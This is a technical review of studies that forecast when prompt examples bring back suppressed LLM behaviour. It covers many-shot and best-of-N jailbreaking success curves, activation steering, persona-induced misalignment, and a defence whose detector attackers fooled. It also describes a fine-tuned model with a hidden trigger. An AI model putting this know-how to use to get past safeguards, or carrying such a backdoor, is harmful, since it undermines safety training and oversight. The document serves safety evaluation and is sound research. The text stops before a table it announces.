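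A formula could also misplace the crossover point and still have a low NRMSE. An 8,000-token prompt holds perhaps 200 of the short personality questions, and in the larger Llama models most of the curve is probably a plateau close to 100%. Suppose a formula is wrong by 10 percentage points at each of the first 10 examples and exactly right at the other 190. If the average probability is 95%, the NRMSE is only 0.024, the same as the narcissism result for Llama 3.1 8B. A direct comparison of predicted and measured crossover points would reveal such an error, but the paper doesn't report one for any real model.

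### What the team carried over from the small models

They carried over the formula but none of the parameters fitted on the synthetic models. For each large model and data set, they re-estimated the prior, the efficiency coefficient $K$ and the plateau from the full curve of that model's measurements. The results are therefore all in-sample fits and demonstrate neither transfer, in the sense used here, nor extrapolation.

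The abstract makes the larger claim that the Bayesian laws accurately predict "in all cases" the conditions under which examples will bring a suppressed behaviour back. This is defensible for the personality tests if "predictions" means the values on a fitted curve, as it routinely does in statistics. The same formula describes synthetic models with 22 million parameters and a Llama model with 405 billion, an 18,000-fold range. A two-task law would have fitted badly if the probability had risen and then fallen, or had risen in two separate steps.

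Most readers will take the sentence to mean that the behaviour's return could have been predicted in advance, and the experiments on real models don't support that. "In all cases" is also hard to defend, because the fit was worst on the only data set made to test many-shot jailbreaking. The versions of the abstract also differ on how the law compares with its rivals. The one listed for the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling says that Arora and colleagues' law "matches" existing ones in accuracy. Another version says "exceed or match", but "matches" better describes the results on real models.

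In their discussion, Arora and colleagues suggest using the law to predict safety failures, because it seems to extrapolate better from a few examples. But they saw that advantage only in synthetic models in which nothing had been suppressed.

The researchers could test extrapolation on real models without collecting new data, since they already have the curves and have published their code. They could start with the personality tests, where the first 5% of a 200-example curve is 10 points, enough to fit a law with few parameters. On HarmBench, the first 5% is only one to three examples, too few to fit any formula. An evaluator would need either perhaps half of the HarmBench curve, which would leave little to predict, or a longer curve that uses more of the Llama models' context window.

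So far, the evidence supports using one formula for both synthetic and real models. Two other findings from the small models would be more useful to a developer: small doses of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) mainly lower the prior, and larger models need larger doses. The team has not tested the second finding on real models, because the seven models came already trained, with unknown doses. It tested a version of the first.

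### Did instruction tuning change only the prior?

Arora and colleagues fitted the Bayesian law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning (the Base and Instruct models). They conclude that the tuning lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour "but not its learnability", and that it changed only the model's prior over tasks, leaving its knowledge of them intact. If this were true, forecasting would be much easier, because an evaluator could measure $K$ and the plateau on the Base model, where the behaviour is easy to elicit, and then estimate only one new number, the prior, for the Instruct model.

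The fitted parameters don't bear it out. The personality tests have two plateaus, one for each answer.

| Data set | $K$, Base | $K$, Instruct | Plateau, Base | Plateau, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.62 and 0.61 | 1.00 and 0.99 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.62 and 0.53 | 1.00 and 0.98 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61 and 0.63 | 1.00 and 0.99 |
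| CREAK | 0.399 | 0.222 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| LogiQA | 0.033 | 1.539 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

On HarmBench, $K$ more than doubled and the plateau fell by more than half. Taken at face value, these values mean that the Instruct model responds faster to each harmful example but levels off at a much lower rate of compliance. Both changes contradict the claim that only the prior changed.

To see how much this would matter for a forecast, suppose that the refusing task gives the harmful opening a probability of 0.001 in both models, and that the Instruct model's prior is also 0.001. (Both numbers are assumptions, because the paper shows the priors only in a plot.) An evaluator who trusted the claim would combine this prior with the Base model's $K$ and plateau, and would predict a 10% rate of the behaviour at 48 examples and a crossover, where harmful replies become the majority, at 72. With the Instruct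 model's own parameters, the rate reaches 10% after 28 examples, 20 earlier than predicted, and there is no crossover at any length.

The HarmBench comparison has several weaknesses, though, and some of them favour the original claim. Instruct may comply as often as Base but have a lower plateau because it starts its answers differently. In that case, Instruct still knows how to comply, and the score fails to detect it. But a score that fails to detect compliance can't be used to predict when compliance will return.

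The parameters are also uncertain. The paper lists only one plateau for HarmBench, so the fit apparently used only the curve for compliant answers and not one for refusals. The curve covers at most a few dozen examples, so a lower plateau with a higher $K$ or prior can fit about equally well, as with the two imaginary models discussed earlier that look alike up to 30 examples. Arora and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the difference between 0.015 and 0.035 may not be real.

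On the personality tests, the changes went in the other direction. $K$ fell to between a quarter and two-fifths of its Base value, and the plateaus rose from about 60% to almost 100%. These results support one part of the claim, that instruction tuning didn't remove the model's ability to adopt an unpleasant personality. After enough examples, Instruct adopts one more reliably than Base.

Each example can have more effect despite the lower $K$, because the evidence per example, $K\ln(P_+/P_-)$, also depends heavily on $P_-$, the probability that the other task gives to the same answer. The paper doesn't list $P_-$, but we can estimate it by assuming that "yes" and "no" share all the probability. For Machiavellianism, $P_-$ is then about 0.39 in Base and below 0.01 in Instruct, and the evidence per example rises from about 0.07 to at least 0.32. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' result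 on Llama 2, where each sentence was about five times stronger evidence after instruction tuning. So the personality tests, too, suggest that training changed more than the prior.

Some of this difference has nothing to do with safety. Base isn't trained to answer questions in a fixed format, and its performance degraded as the prompts grew, which would lower its plateaus. It learned little from the examples in the ability tests, where its plateaus of 0.53 on true/false questions and 0.23 on four-way multiple choice are about what guessing would give. When a curve is flat, $K$ has nothing to measure, so the 46-fold difference in $K$ on LogiQA is probably meaningless.

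Arora and colleagues also argue that the posterior, the law's weight on the harmful task, eventually saturates even in the Instruct model, but the formula guarantees this whatever the data look like. When examples come from one task, the fitting procedure forces that task to give the examples a higher probability than any other task does, so its weight must approach 1 as examples are added. Saturation also need not mean that the behaviour is common. With a plateau of 0.39, the model uses the harmful opening less than half of the time even if the weight reaches 1.

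This comparison covers one pair of models, and Meta's instruction tuning combined several kinds of training with many aims, so we can't use it to tell what a known amount of suppression training does. The evidence from more targeted training is mixed. Anthropic found that the slope of the power law stayed about the same, while Ackerman and Panickssery's training flattened it. An evaluator should therefore assume that the prior, the evidence per example and the plateau can all change, and measure each one.

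### Later work on other models

No paper published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have carried fitted parameters from small models to a large one, or to have repeated Arora and colleagues' real-model test. Other papers have reused the shape of the curve. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) fits a similar S-curve to models that learn the structure of a graph from their prompt, but again estimates the parameters from the same curves it describes. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* predicts where answers to personality tests flip, and Zhang and colleagues predict success rates for combinations of prompt settings left out of the fit, but this is not the same as predicting how a new model will behave.

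The formula in *Belief or Circuitry?* has one feature that matters for transfer. The evidence grows with $N^{1-\alpha}$ instead of $N$, where $N$ is the length of the context, so later examples add less than earlier ones. The midpoint of the curve then comes at

$$N^*=\left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

where $b$ is the log-odds of the prior and $\gamma$ the strength of the evidence. With $\alpha=0$, doubling the prior's log-odds doubles $N^*$, as in the Bayesian law. With $\alpha=0.5$, it quadruples $N^*$. A relation between safety training and the prior therefore can't give a crossover point unless the forecaster also knows how quickly the evidence fades, and whether that depends on the size of the model.

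Zhang and colleagues' results hint at how the law might vary with model size. They tested four Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 30 billion parameters. The larger models gave fewer harmful replies without examples, but the gap narrowed as examples were added. Over the first 12 examples, the log-odds of a harmful reply rose about 20% more in the largest model than in the smallest, whether the attack used text, images or both. Lower starting rates and faster learning would move the crossover in opposite directions. But the requests were designed to provoke harmful answers even without examples, so the starting rates aren't clean measurements of a prior. The largest model also uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so its effective size is debatable.

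The format of the prompt can matter as much as the model. Ackerman and Panickssery tested what happens when a company strips the official markers for the user's and assistant's turns from incoming text, so that an attacker has to make up substitutes. On three of their four data sets, this flattened the slope significantly, even though the model's weights hadn't changed. Arora and colleagues used each model's own chat format, which is sensible for measuring models as people use them, but it means that the format changes along with the model when the law's parameters are compared between families.

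Research on fine-tuning suggests that a dose of suppression may be hard to define. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained models on one data set and then trained them back until their behaviour scored the same as before. The models still gave the first data set a higher probability than the original model did, and the difference was generally larger after longer initial training. Two models with the same behavioural score can therefore differ in what they have retained, so researchers need to record how much training each model had as well as its refusal rate.

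*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises earlier findings that more deeply aligned models revert faster under further fine-tuning, and that larger models rebound more strongly. These findings all come from changing the weights. If examples in a prompt had the same effect, a larger dose would lower the prior but also make each example stronger evidence, which would cancel some of the protection.

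### An experiment that would test transfer

In a real test, the experimenter must control the amount of suppression, so a released instruction-tuned model with an unknown training history is unsuitable. It would be better to suppress the same behaviour in base models of several sizes from one family. A harmless yes/no behaviour would suit this best, because differences in wording then don't matter.

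The experiment would go as follows.

1. Apply five doses of SFT to each of five small model sizes, and repeat some of the runs with different random seeds. Choose the doses so that most of the models cross over within their context window.
2. Measure every model's curve with the same examples in the same format, and fit the law to each.
3. Fit a relation between the parameters and the model's size and dose, using only the small models.
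4. Freeze that relation and publish a predicted crossover point for a much larger model, with an interval.
5. Give the large model its dose, run the full test and compare.

For the third step, let $N$ now stand for the number of parameters and $D$ for the number of suppression examples. A simple relation for the prior is

$$\ln\frac{\rho_+}{\rho_-}=a+b\ln N+c\ln D+e\,\ln N\,\ln D.$$

The last term lets the effect of a dose depend on size, as the synthetic experiment suggests it does. The Base and Instruct comparison shows that a relation for the prior alone isn't enough, so the logarithm of the evidence per example, $d$, needs an equation of the same form. Transferring $d$ as a whole is safer than transferring $K$ and the two probabilities inside it, since errors in those can offset one another within a fit. With four coefficients in each equation, 25 small models would provide enough data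 to detect a wrong form. The forecast also has to include whether the plateau will be above 50%, because if it isn't, there is no crossover to predict.

Suppose that, at one dose, the small models give these results.

| Parameters | Prior (log-odds) | Evidence per example | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | −9 | 0.080 | 113 |
| 1 billion | −8 | 0.100 | 80 |
| 10 billion | −7 | 0.125 | 56 |

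Continuing both trends to 100 billion parameters gives a prior of −6 and evidence of 0.156 per example, which predicts a crossover at 38 examples. An evaluator who extrapolated only the prior and kept the last value of $d$ would predict 48. If the large model crossed over at 60, both forecasts would be too early, the first by a factor of 1.6.

Simply extending the last column, without using the law, does just as well here. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the crossover point by about 0.7, which gives a prediction of 39. The Bayesian law is worth the extra work only if it predicts better than this. It is more likely to do so when size and dose vary separately, or when some of the small models don't cross over within their context window, leaving gaps in the last column.

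Researchers should also compare the law's forecast with one from a short test of the large model itself. Running that model with 10 or 20 examples takes little compute, and extending the resulting curve requires no small models. If this forecast is as accurate as the transferred one, the small models have added nothing. Combining the two might work best, with the small models providing a range for the plateau, which a short curve can't determine, and the large model providing its own starting level.

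One large model isn't enough to judge the law, because a forecast with a wide interval can easily be right once by luck. Testing several target models at different doses would show whether the forecasts are consistently too high or too low. A target from another family would be an even harder test, and probably a more relevant one for an evaluator outside the company that trained the model, who may have no smaller models from the same family to measure.

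## Predicting the number of examples at which behaviour flips

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues predicted crossover points for instruction-tuned models in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025, revised in March 2026). They varied the number of examples in the prompt and the strength of an intervention on the model's internal state, without changing the models' weights.

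### Steering and examples in one formula

The intervention is *activation steering*. Each layer of a language model represents the text being processed as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers ran a model on yes/no questions about a personality trait, once with the answer that fits the trait and once with the opposite answer. They averaged the activations for each set of answers and subtracted the second average from the first to get the steering vector. Adding $m$ times this vector to one layer's activations while the model answers makes the trait more likely if $m$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

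Their *belief dynamics model* puts steering and examples into one equation for the log-odds of the behaviour:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The last two terms have the same form as in *Belief or Circuitry?*, with $N$ now the number of examples. The log-odds of the prior, $b$, are negative for a suppressed behaviour, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly it fades. One unit of steering adds $a$. (An intermediate equation in the paper has the signs reversed. With the usual logistic function, it would make the behaviour rarer as examples are added.)

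The steering term is based on the assumption that a model represents a trait as a direction in its activations. If so, adding the steering vector raises the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, just as a higher prior would. The team therefore treats steering as a change in the model's prior, and examples as evidence.

Results from a different task suggest that steering reproduces only part of what examples do. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Llama 3.1 8B inferred which of two networks of words was in its prompt. Steering with a single vector moved its predictions 45% of the way from one network to the other. Replacing its late-layer activations with those from a prompt about the other network moved the predictions almost all the way.

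For the evidence term, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the $n$th example adds $A\,n^{-\alpha}$ to the log-odds, a shape they borrow from Anthropic's power law. The total after $N$ examples is then

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}A\,n^{-\alpha}\approx\frac{A}{1-\alpha}N^{1-\alpha}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the 100th example adds a tenth as much evidence as the first, whereas in the Bayesian law every example adds the same amount. The finished formula is only loosely linked to Anthropic's power-law result, because once the behaviour is common, the negative log-likelihood it predicts falls faster than any power law. The case for assuming that later examples add less evidence therefore depends on how well the formula predicts.

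With steering included, the crossover point is

$$N^*(m)=\left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $a\,m+b$ is positive, the behaviour is the more likely answer even without examples. The next table shows a hypothetical model with $b=-6$, $a=2$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$.

| Steering strength | Log-odds without examples | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −8 | 64 |
| 0 | −6 | 36 |
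| 1 | −4 | 16 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 |

One unit of steering moves the crossover by 12 examples at the bottom of the table and by 28 at the top. The shift is larger at the top because a very low prior takes many examples to overcome, and each late example adds little evidence.

The formula has no ceiling, so the probability eventually approaches 100% as long as $\gamma$ is positive. It therefore predicts a crossover for every behaviour, and couldn't have predicted the 39% plateau that Arora and colleagues fitted on harmful requests. *Belief or Circuitry?* adds a floor and a ceiling, but the ceiling is as hard to estimate early as the plateau in the Bayesian law.

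### What a correlation of 0.98 means

Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B as checks. The five data sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning, with 1,000 yes/no questions each. The team measured the probability of the trait-matching answer at 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, and averaged over 100 random sequences of examples at each length. They repeated this at 33 steering strengths and used 29 in the fits, presumably dropping the most extreme. Very strong steering pushed the probability towards 50% even in long prompts, which the formula can't describe.

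This left 725 averages for each model and data set, to which they fitted the four parameters. The predictions correlated very highly with measurements on held-out data.

| Language model | All points | Crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correlation was also 0.98 for Llama 3.1 70B, which began to match the traits after only a few examples. It was 0.96 on a task with swapped sentiment labels, where Llama 3.1 8B needed far more examples. It fell to 0.87 for traits that models show readily, such as an interest in science.

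The held-out curves differed in steering strength, though, not prompt length, so they don't test whether the formula extrapolates to longer prompts. In each of ten rounds, the team left out two or three neighbouring strengths and fitted the formula to the rest. Between −1 and 1, the strengths were only 0.1 apart, so the formula might predict the curves at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 after being fitted to the curves at 0.1 and 0.5, all the way to 128 examples. Averaging the crossovers at 0.1 and 0.5 would probably have worked well too, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

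A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the errors. If the true crossovers were 10, 20 and 40 examples and the forecasts were 20, 40 and 80, the correlation would be 1, even though every forecast was double the true value. The paper doesn't report how many examples the forecasts were off by on average.

A rough calculation suggests that the errors were usually small. Suppose the behaviour jumped from 0% to 100% at each crossover, with half of the 725 points on each side. A forecast that placed all 29 jumps one measured length too early would get 29 points wrong, and the correlation would drop to about 0.92. The reported correlation is higher, at 0.98, so most forecasts were probably off by no more than one measured length, such as from 28 to 32 examples or from 64 to 80. A few forecasts could still have been off by much more.

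The choice of data sets also made the task easier. The team picked behaviours that they expected to reach nearly 100% within 128 examples. This makes sense for studying crossovers, but it doesn't address whether a crossover will happen at all. They present their result as "a concrete prediction for the phenomenon of many-shot jailbreaking", but none of the data sets contains harmful requests.

Steering might still help with a real forecast. Suppose an evaluator can use at most 16 examples and tests the imaginary model in the table. Without steering, the behaviour reaches only 12%. With steering strengths of 1, 1.5 and 2, the model crosses over at 16, 9 and 4 examples. These three crossovers determine $\alpha$ and the ratios $a/\gamma$ and $b/\gamma$, and the formula then correctly predicts that the unsteered model crosses over at 36 examples.

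Bigelow and colleagues could try this on their existing data by hiding every prompt with more than 16 examples. The method requires access to the model's activations, and it won't work on every model. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini, and usually worked in only one or a few layers of the others.

### A forecast for harmful requests

Zhang and colleagues did test a forecast on harmful requests, using models that take both images and text. In their theory, a prompt has $k$ examples, of which a share $r$ is harmful. Each harmful example adds $u$ to the log-odds that the model is in a harmful mode, and each harmless one subtracts $v$:

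$$L=L_0+k\,[\,r\,u-(1-r)\,v\,].$$

Examples that match the harmful mode more strongly have a larger $u$. Examples from the same category of harm partly repeat one another, so their combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

The formula that the team fitted to its measurements is simpler:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=c_0+c_1h+c_2r+c_3s+c_4g.$$

Here $p$ is the attack success rate, $h$ is the number of harmful examples, and $g$ is the number of harm categories they cover. The strength $s$ is how heavily the researchers altered the images or text to make the model comply. They fitted the five coefficients to some configurations and predicted $p$ for others, with a mean absolute error of 3.07 percentage points.

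This error, unlike a correlation, can be converted into a number of examples. Success rates typically rose by about two points per example between 4 and 12 examples, so an error of three points near the crossover shifts the forecast by only one or two examples. The test included recent commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

However, the conditions were much easier than those most evaluators face. No prompt had more than 12 examples. The researchers had also altered the final requests, so 11% to 42% of attacks succeeded with no examples, and 47% to 73% succeeded with 12. They therefore never tested whether the formula could predict from measurements in which the behaviour was rare.

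The paper also states that the fitted and held-out configurations don't overlap, but it doesn't report how many there were of each, how the team chose them, or whether each language model had its own coefficients. If the held-out configurations lay between fitted ones, the forecasts didn't extrapolate.

The fitted formula also adds terms that the theory multiplies. Suppose an attacker replaces half of the harmful examples in a prompt with harmless ones. In the theory, this removes ten times as much evidence from a prompt with 120 examples as from one with 12. In the fitted formula, the share $r$ has the same effect at every prompt length. The strength of the alterations likewise adds the same amount however many harmful examples there are, whereas the theory would multiply it by their number. The two may predict similar rates with 12 examples or fewer, but they diverge in long prompts. The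 small error is therefore good evidence for the fitted formula for prompts with up to 12 examples, but only indirect evidence for the theory.

Both versions also treat each additional harmful example as equally strong evidence, unless the theory's correction for repetition applies, but the measurements suggest that the first few examples have more effect. Measured in log-odds, the success rate rises by an average of 0.86 over the first four examples, 0.36 over the next four and 0.36 over the last four. The first four had the largest effect in all 21 combinations of language model and attack type.

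This looks like the fading evidence in the belief dynamics model. But the rates would look similar if the first example caused a jump and each further example added a constant amount. Twelve examples are too few to tell these explanations apart, which would give different forecasts for a prompt with 100.

The number of examples alone isn't enough to predict the success rate. With eight harmful examples and altered images, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 31% of the time when the examples all came from one category of harm, and 46% when they came from eight categories. A crossover point therefore applies only to a particular mix of examples, and an evaluator should report the mix along with the number. Spreading the examples over several turns of a conversation mattered less. On Qwen3-VL-8B, attacks using eight examples with altered images and text succeeded 54% of the time across several turns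 and 59% in a single turn.

### Harmless examples as counter-evidence

If harmful examples raise the log-odds, harmless ones should lower them, and Zhang and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. When two of eight examples were harmful, image attacks succeeded about as often as with no examples (within two percentage points for every model), so the six harmless examples roughly cancelled the effect of the two harmful ones.

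The team built a defence on this. A separate detector estimates how risky each input is. The system leaves low-risk inputs alone and refuses the riskiest. For those in between, it inserts five harmless examples just before the final question. The next table shows attack success rates on Qwen3-VL-8B and the model's average score on general benchmarks.

| Defence | Altered images | Altered text | Both | General score |
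|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 53.1% | 58.5% | 72.1 |
| Harmless examples in every prompt | 38.1% | 36.5% | 42.0% | 70.3 |
| Full defence with detector | 25.6% | 24.4% | 28.0% | 71.5 |

The full defence more than halved the attack success rate, but it lowered the general score by 0.6 points and made responses 9% to 18% slower, depending on the model. Some of the reduction in successful attacks came from refusals rather than counter-evidence. On image attacks, refusals alone reduced the success rate to 46.8%, while harmless examples alone had a larger effect, reducing it to 34.9%.

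In the belief dynamics model, a fixed number of harmless examples lowers $b$, which delays the crossover but doesn't prevent it. We can estimate the delay from the team's figures for image attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B. Putting five harmless examples in every prompt lowered the log-odds by about 0.8, and after the first four harmful examples, each further one raised them by about 0.08. If that rate continued, about ten more harmful examples would cancel the effect of the five harmless ones. The main tests of the defence used only eight harmful examples, so nobody knows whether it works in prompts with hundreds.

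The system could respond by inserting more harmless examples, but this further reduces the model's general ability. With eight harmless examples in every prompt, the general score of the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, fell from 59.2 to 56.1.

Attackers can also target the detector. When the researchers altered images to fool it as well, the success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B rose again, from 25.6% to 46.8%. Hardening the detector reduced it only to 40.8%. The researchers also expect the defence to work less well when the harmful examples cover many categories, because a fixed set of harmless examples can't counter them all.

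### When examples change answers to unrelated questions

Examples can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that they never mention. Berczi, Kim and colleagues showed this in a 2026 post, *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They filled prompts with harmless biographical facts about Hitler, written as questions and answers. With about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler in half of its answers. The belief dynamics model fitted the relationship between this rate and the number of facts well.

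As the share of these answers rose, the model's answers to unrelated questions got worse. On five questions about topics such as gender roles, an alignment score from an AI judge fell from about 92 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74, partly because many of those questions had little to do with the persona. An evaluator who tested the model only on the subject of the examples would have missed both changes.

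The effect depends on the persona. Up to 90 facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names produced essentially no shift, although they came from the same earlier research on fine-tuning as the Hitler facts. Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples can bring out a persona only if it is coherent and appeared in the model's pretraining data. This fits the Bayesian law's assumption of a fixed list of tasks.

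*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used the same method with 15 historical personas, also on Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows how often the model identified as the persona, and an AI judge's rating of how well its answers to open-ended questions fitted the persona.

| Facts in prompt | Identified as the persona | In-character score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
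| 0 | 0% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 25.1% | 13.1 |
| 20 | 46.9% | 28.4 |
| 32 | 50.4% | 30.4 |

The model adopted the more famous personas 80% to 100% of the time and never adopted the more obscure ones, so this result doesn't show a crossover at 32 facts. A formula fitted to the average would wrongly predict a crossover for the obscure figures and overestimate the number of facts needed for the famous ones. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages, over random questions and sequences of examples, so their crossovers may not apply to a particular prompt.

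The in-character score rose much less than the identity score, so adopting a name doesn't mean adopting a whole worldview. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that the model's internal representations of true and false statements changed only slightly when examples were added to the prompt, which suggests that the model was mostly playing a role.

How a prompt presents its examples also affects behaviour. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) kept harmful answers the same and varied the text around them. Framing the answers as demonstrations raised the rate of misaligned replies to unrelated questions by 30.0 percentage points for finance answers and 31.6 points for sports answers. None of the formulas above has a term for framing, so an evaluator would have to refit them for each type of prompt.

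Berczi and colleagues also tested counter-evidence by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, then filling its prompt with a normal assistant's answers. When the model had been trained for two passes through the data, these answers restored 68% of the alignment it had lost. After five passes, they restored only 14%.

The team proposes that fine-tuning and examples both add to the same log-odds. If so, an evaluator could measure the shift from a given amount of safety training and calculate the new crossover directly. But they leave a joint fit of the two effects to future work, and some of their results don't seem to fit simple addition. After one or two passes, the first four to eight normal answers made the persona more likely, perhaps because their format resembled the training data.

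They also trained a version of GPT-4.1 to show the persona only when a special marker appeared. Examples of normal answers with the marker reduced the persona's rate from 60% to 0%, but examples without it raised the rate to 72%. A defence that inserts harmless examples could therefore backfire if the model has a hidden trigger.

Predictions of how far a behaviour spreads have worked across models, but so far only for fine-tuning, not prompts. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, then measured how often they did so in other domains. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the rate outside the training domain was close to a linear function of the rate inside it.

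A line fitted on four of the models predicted the fifth with a median $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.94 for sycophantic answers and 0.67 for unsafe ones. The line therefore transfers to a new model, although the evaluator still has to measure that model's rate in the training domain. If a similar line holds for behaviour that examples bring out, an evaluator could combine that line with a predicted curve for the behaviour to estimate how many examples it takes to affect unrelated answers.

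## Forecasting from few attempts to many, and from known models to new ones

Someone who wants a harmful answer can fill a prompt with examples, or they can send a request repeatedly, with small variations, until the model complies once. In the second case, an evaluator can plot success against the number of attempts instead of the number of examples. The usual measure is the *attack success rate* after $N$ attempts (ASR@N), which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully at least once in $N$ attempts.

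### Why many unlikely attempts add up

If each attempt at a single request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability that all $N$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^N$, which falls exponentially with $N$. With $p=0.1\%$, an attacker has a 10% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and 99.3% in 5,000.

A test set contains many requests, and $p$ can differ between them by orders of magnitude. The next table shows three requests and their average.

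| Attempts | $p=10\%$ | $p=1\%$ | $p=0.1\%$ | ASR@N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 9.5% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average rises much more gradually than any of the three curves, because by the time the model has answered one request, a harder one is just starting to give way. With many requests, the average failure rate can follow a smooth power law. For example, if $p$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is

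$$\int_0^1(1-p)^N\,dp=\frac{1}{N+1},$$

which is close to a power law with an exponent of 1. After $N$ attempts, the requests still unanswered are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/N$, and about one request in $N$ is that hard.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, 2025) proved the general result that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate falls as $N^{-b}$ for large $N$ if and only if the density of $p$ near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$. A smaller $b$ means a larger share of requests that the model hardly ever answers, so the average success rate rises more slowly.

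They checked this on 159 harmful requests. The failure rate on each request fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average across requests followed a power law for most models. Llama 3 8B was the exception, and its success rate rose faster than any power law. The attack broke every request on that model within the available attempts, so no very hard requests remained to slow the rise.

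### The first forecasts

The data on harmful requests came from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which sent each request to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several other models up to 10,000 times, making small random changes to the text each time. Asked once without changes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests. With the changes, it answered 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000.

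Hughes and colleagues fitted the formula

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N)=a\,N^{-b}.$$

When ASR@N is close to 100%, the left side is almost equal to the failure rate, so the equation is nearly the power law described above. They fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate after 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio, or 4.6 overall. These predictions extrapolated beyond the fitted data, unlike Arora and colleagues' fits to real models.

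The forecast for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was fairly easy, though, because the attack's success rate was already 68% after 500 attempts. An evaluator who assumed no further change would have missed the final figure by only 10 points. The forecasts were also consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates, and underestimating is the more dangerous error in a safety forecast.

The fitted curve depends on the attack as well as the model. When the team repeated requests to GPT-4o 500 times without random changes, the success rate was only about 1/22 of the rate with changes. A forecast based on plain repetition would therefore have greatly underestimated how often the attack with random changes succeeds.

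Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, identified statistical problems with fitting a straight line to such curves on logarithmic axes. Ordinary regression assumes independent errors of equal size, but an evaluator calculates every point on the curve from the same attempts, so the errors are correlated, and some points are more precise than others. The early part of a curve also may not follow the power law that holds later. Finally, the straight-line fit can predict success rates above 100%. The formula above can't, but it has the other problems.

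### Fitting the spread of probabilities

An evaluator can avoid these problems by first estimating how $p$ varies between requests and then calculating the curve from that estimate. Kazdan and colleagues did this with a Beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family for values between 0 and 1. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distribution in a method called SABER and tests the method on several kinds of attack.

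The Beta distribution has a density proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. Averaging $(1-p)^N$ over it gives

$$1-\text{ASR@}N=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The failure rate is therefore a power law with exponent $\alpha$, as Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem requires. A larger $\alpha$ means faster growth in success. (One remark in the paper has this backwards, but its formulas are right.)

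The constant in front depends on $\beta$, which may be poorly estimated. If the evaluator has already measured the success rate after $n$ attempts, they can divide the law at $N$ by the law at $n$, and the constant cancels:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N\approx(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimator. Suppose ASR@100 is 70% and $\alpha$ is 0.3. The failure rate at 100 attempts is 30%, and ten times as many attempts multiply it by $0.1^{0.3}$, or about 0.5. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore a failure rate of 15%, or a success rate of 85%.

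The formula also gives the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate, but this forecast is far more sensitive to $\alpha$. The table starts from the same 70% at 100 attempts.

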